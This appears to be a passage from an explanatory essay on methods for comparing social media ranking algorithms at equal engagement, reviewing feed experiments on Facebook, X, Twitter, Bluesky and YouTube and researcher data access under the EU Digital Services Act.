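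Effects per minute are not quite the same as effects at equal time. Time spent on a platform is a mediator, because the feed changes it and it may change attitudes. Dividing an effect by minutes assumes every minute has the same effect. But when a feed becomes duller, people probably give up the last few minutes of a session, and those minutes may have a different effect from the rest.

Comparing only people who happened to spend 30 minutes a day on each feed would be worse, for the same reason as selecting training runs with equal scores. Researchers could instead pay everyone to use the platform for exactly 30 minutes a day, which would hold time fixed but make some participants read far more than they normally do.

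### A comparison feed that changes

Bagchi and colleagues criticized the Facebook experiment in a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* After the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's usual ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. The change reduced misinformation for the group on the usual feed, so readers might wrongly conclude that the algorithm also limits misinformation at other times. Guess and colleagues had cautioned in their paper that another ranking system might have produced different results.

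The criticism affects how far the results generalize more than whether the comparison was fair. Random assignment still shows how the chronological feed compared with the algorithm Facebook was running in those months, but not how it would compare with Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary year.

Facebook's usual ranking has continued to change. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook showed less news in that period, with the sharpest reductions for low-quality sources. When the policy ended in 2025, users' reactions to news rose again, especially to low-quality news. Two experiments that compare a new feed with "the usual feed" in different years may therefore have different baselines.

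### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most people in a feed-switching experiment have already used the platform's algorithm for years. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In summer 2023 they assigned 4,965 US users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks.

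Among people who had used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm engaged more with X, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no significant effect on either measure. Affective polarization did not change in either direction.

The accounts people follow help explain the difference. The algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and people who turned it off kept the accounts they already followed. After seven weeks with the algorithm, a person's chronological feed would have included 60% more posts from conservative accounts than if they had never switched to it. So a chronological feed is not a baseline free of the algorithm's influence. Unmeasured differences between people who had chosen each feed may also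 contribute.

Gauthier and colleagues also checked whether heavier use could explain the change in views. The effects remained when they controlled for how much people used X after the switch. But the switch affected use, as they point out, so controlling for use can introduce the bias described earlier. This check is therefore only modest evidence that the mix of posts mattered.

The mix of posts did change considerably. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while posts from news outlets fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. People would have had to view about 17% more posts in the chronological feed to see as many conservative ones.

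None of this shows whether X's algorithm has to favor conservative posts to be engaging. Answering that would require a second algorithm that is equally engaging but doesn't favor those posts.

### Feeds that users value equally

Performance can also mean how much users value what they see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-based feed and the first ten from a chronological feed. Each user then rated these tweets in random order, judging the same number from each feed.

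Users valued the engagement-based feed 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological feed, so the two are nearly matched on this measure. But tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. They also left readers feeling worse about the other party. For political tweets alone, users preferred the chronological selection.

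Twitter's tests had found that people spend more time on the engagement-based feed, so the feeds are not matched on engagement. In everyday use, people would probably read more tweets on that feed, so the feeds would differ more in the number of hostile tweets each user sees than in the share of tweets that are hostile.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated. It contained the ten that the person most wanted to see, with ties broken at random. This feed reduced anger and hostility compared with the engagement-based feed, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side of politics. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

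They then broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility. Ties were common because users had only three possible ratings (yes, indifferent and no). Breaking ties differently can't change the total rating of the chosen tweets, so this version exactly matches the third feed on what users said they wanted. It had far fewer hostile tweets than the engagement-based and chronological feeds, and it didn't show people more tweets from their own side. But nobody measured how long people would have spent on it, and a platform would choose from far more than 20 tweets.

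In a longer experiment on the platform Bluesky, researchers randomly assigned people to one of three feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). One favored engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users. Compared with people on the engagement-based feed, those on the third feed saw less toxic content and reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election. If enjoyment is the measure of performance, the third feed performed better, so lower performance can't explain its smaller side effect.

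### Changing the order of posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only how prominent hostile political posts were. They recruited 1,256 X users for ten days in summer 2024 and left their feeds unchanged for the first three. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

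In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. It removed nothing, a co-author told Northeastern University, so anyone who kept scrolling could still see the same posts. In a second experiment, it moved hostile posts up. These came from other participants' feeds, so the two groups did not have the same posts available. All groups had the same delay of about three seconds when they first opened the feed.

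People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder.

Reduced use can't explain much of the drop in hostile posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day before the change, and about 17 of them (10.6%) were hostile. Re-ranking reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91%, which would leave one or two a day. Viewing 10% fewer posts with the same mix would have removed fewer than two.

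The effect on engagement is less clear. The earlier version reports no significant difference in time spent, but that doesn't show the groups were equally engaged. People reposted 0.74% of posts in the control group and 0.46% in the group with fewer hostile posts. The second rate is more than a third lower, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

In the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw, according to ScienceBlog. In the earlier version, their rate of likes per post was lower (4.15% compared with 4.96%, again within chance), so the direction of this difference seems to depend on the analysis.

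### Five new rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer browser experiment. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X with either the usual ranking or one of five new ones. Two of the new rankings only reordered posts, for example by favoring curiosity and compassion. The other three also added or replaced posts, so they changed which posts were available.

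The researchers took two precautions that make the comparison fairer. A slower feed might drive people away, so their server returned every feed after the same half-second delay, including in the control group. They also included only people who kept the extension for at least a week. This requirement could not bias the results by excluding people who uninstalled the extension because of the new rankings, since those rankings started at least 14 days after sign-up.

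The table gives the average effect of the five new rankings.

| Outcome | Change from the usual ranking |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |

Someone who experienced all three average changes in time would spend 15 seconds less per day on the platforms. Total time is therefore nearly matched, so reduced use probably doesn't explain the small drop in polarization. However, some time moved from Facebook and Reddit to X, which might affect attitudes even if the total stayed the same.

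The increase in time spent on X is surprising if its usual ranking already maximizes time. Stray and colleagues reasonably conclude that we can't assume every platform is on the Pareto frontier between social benefit and profit. But X may be aiming for something other than time on desktop computers, such as advertising income or use on phones. The surveys also measured each person's polarization once across all three platforms, so they can't show that the new rankings reduced polarization on X in particular while increasing time there.

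Two of the rankings reduced polarization by almost the same amount. One favored constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, which reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations. The other added news from reliable sources and reduced it by 0.044. Adding news made people's experiences worse by 0.068 standard deviations, while the first ranking had no significant effect on them. The first ranking therefore looks like the better choice, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

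### Bots that behave like a particular user

Experiments can hold user behavior fixed by using bots instead of people, who respond to a feed by changing what they click and when they leave. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used more than 150 Google accounts. The researchers could clear an account's history and then have a bot watch the videos that a real person had watched. Each bot spent half as long on a video as the person had, so its watch times still reflected which videos had interested the person more.

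After this shared history, one bot continued with the person's real choices, while others followed a rule, such as choosing from YouTube's recommendations. The difference between them is an estimate of how the recommendations depart from what the person chose. On average, bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than bots that copied real people, and the gap was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan videos.

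This result covers the mix of videos, not the amount of viewing. Suppose recommendations lower the partisan share of someone's viewing from 40% to 30% but also lead them to watch 15 videos a day instead of 10. They then watch 4.5 partisan videos a day, up from 4. A study using bots that watch a fixed number of videos would miss this increase. Bots can also be used to measure what a recommender shows, but not whether it persuades anyone, because they have no political views.

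### What outsiders cannot match

To compare two feeds at equal engagement, researchers need to try a range of settings for at least one of them. Independent researchers can do some of this with a browser extension. For example, they could move hostile posts down by different amounts and add more entertaining posts until people spent as much time as before.

Researchers working without a platform's cooperation can't do the same in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. They also can't see which posts the platform considered but didn't show, or how much engagement it expected from each. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. They note that working without X also limited their sample size.

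Even a platform would find some effects hard to measure. If only one user gets a new feed, people still write posts for the old one, whereas journalists and politicians might change what they post if everyone got it. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to reduce polarization further, but their experiment couldn't test this. A platform could try a new feed on whole communities, though people also read posts from other communities.

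### What European law gives researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get some of the missing data. Article 40 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and like counts.

The same article also covers data that is not public. Researchers apply to a national regulator for access, under detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must help people understand risks to society in the EU or judge what platforms do about them. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously threaten security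 or trade secrets.

The rules give examples of data researchers can request, including data on recommendations, what individual users saw, and the results of a platform's own tests of new features. They do not entitle researchers to run experiments on a platform's users.

Researchers with access to a platform's past tests might be able to compare side effects at equal time spent without running a new experiment. Platforms routinely try ranking changes on randomly chosen users and record how much time those users spend. For example, two changes might each raise time spent by 1%, while one increases views of hostile posts by 6% and the other by 1%. Both tests should have run in the same period and started from the same usual feed. As with training runs, the researchers would also need to check on a separate group of users that the two changes raise time spent equally.
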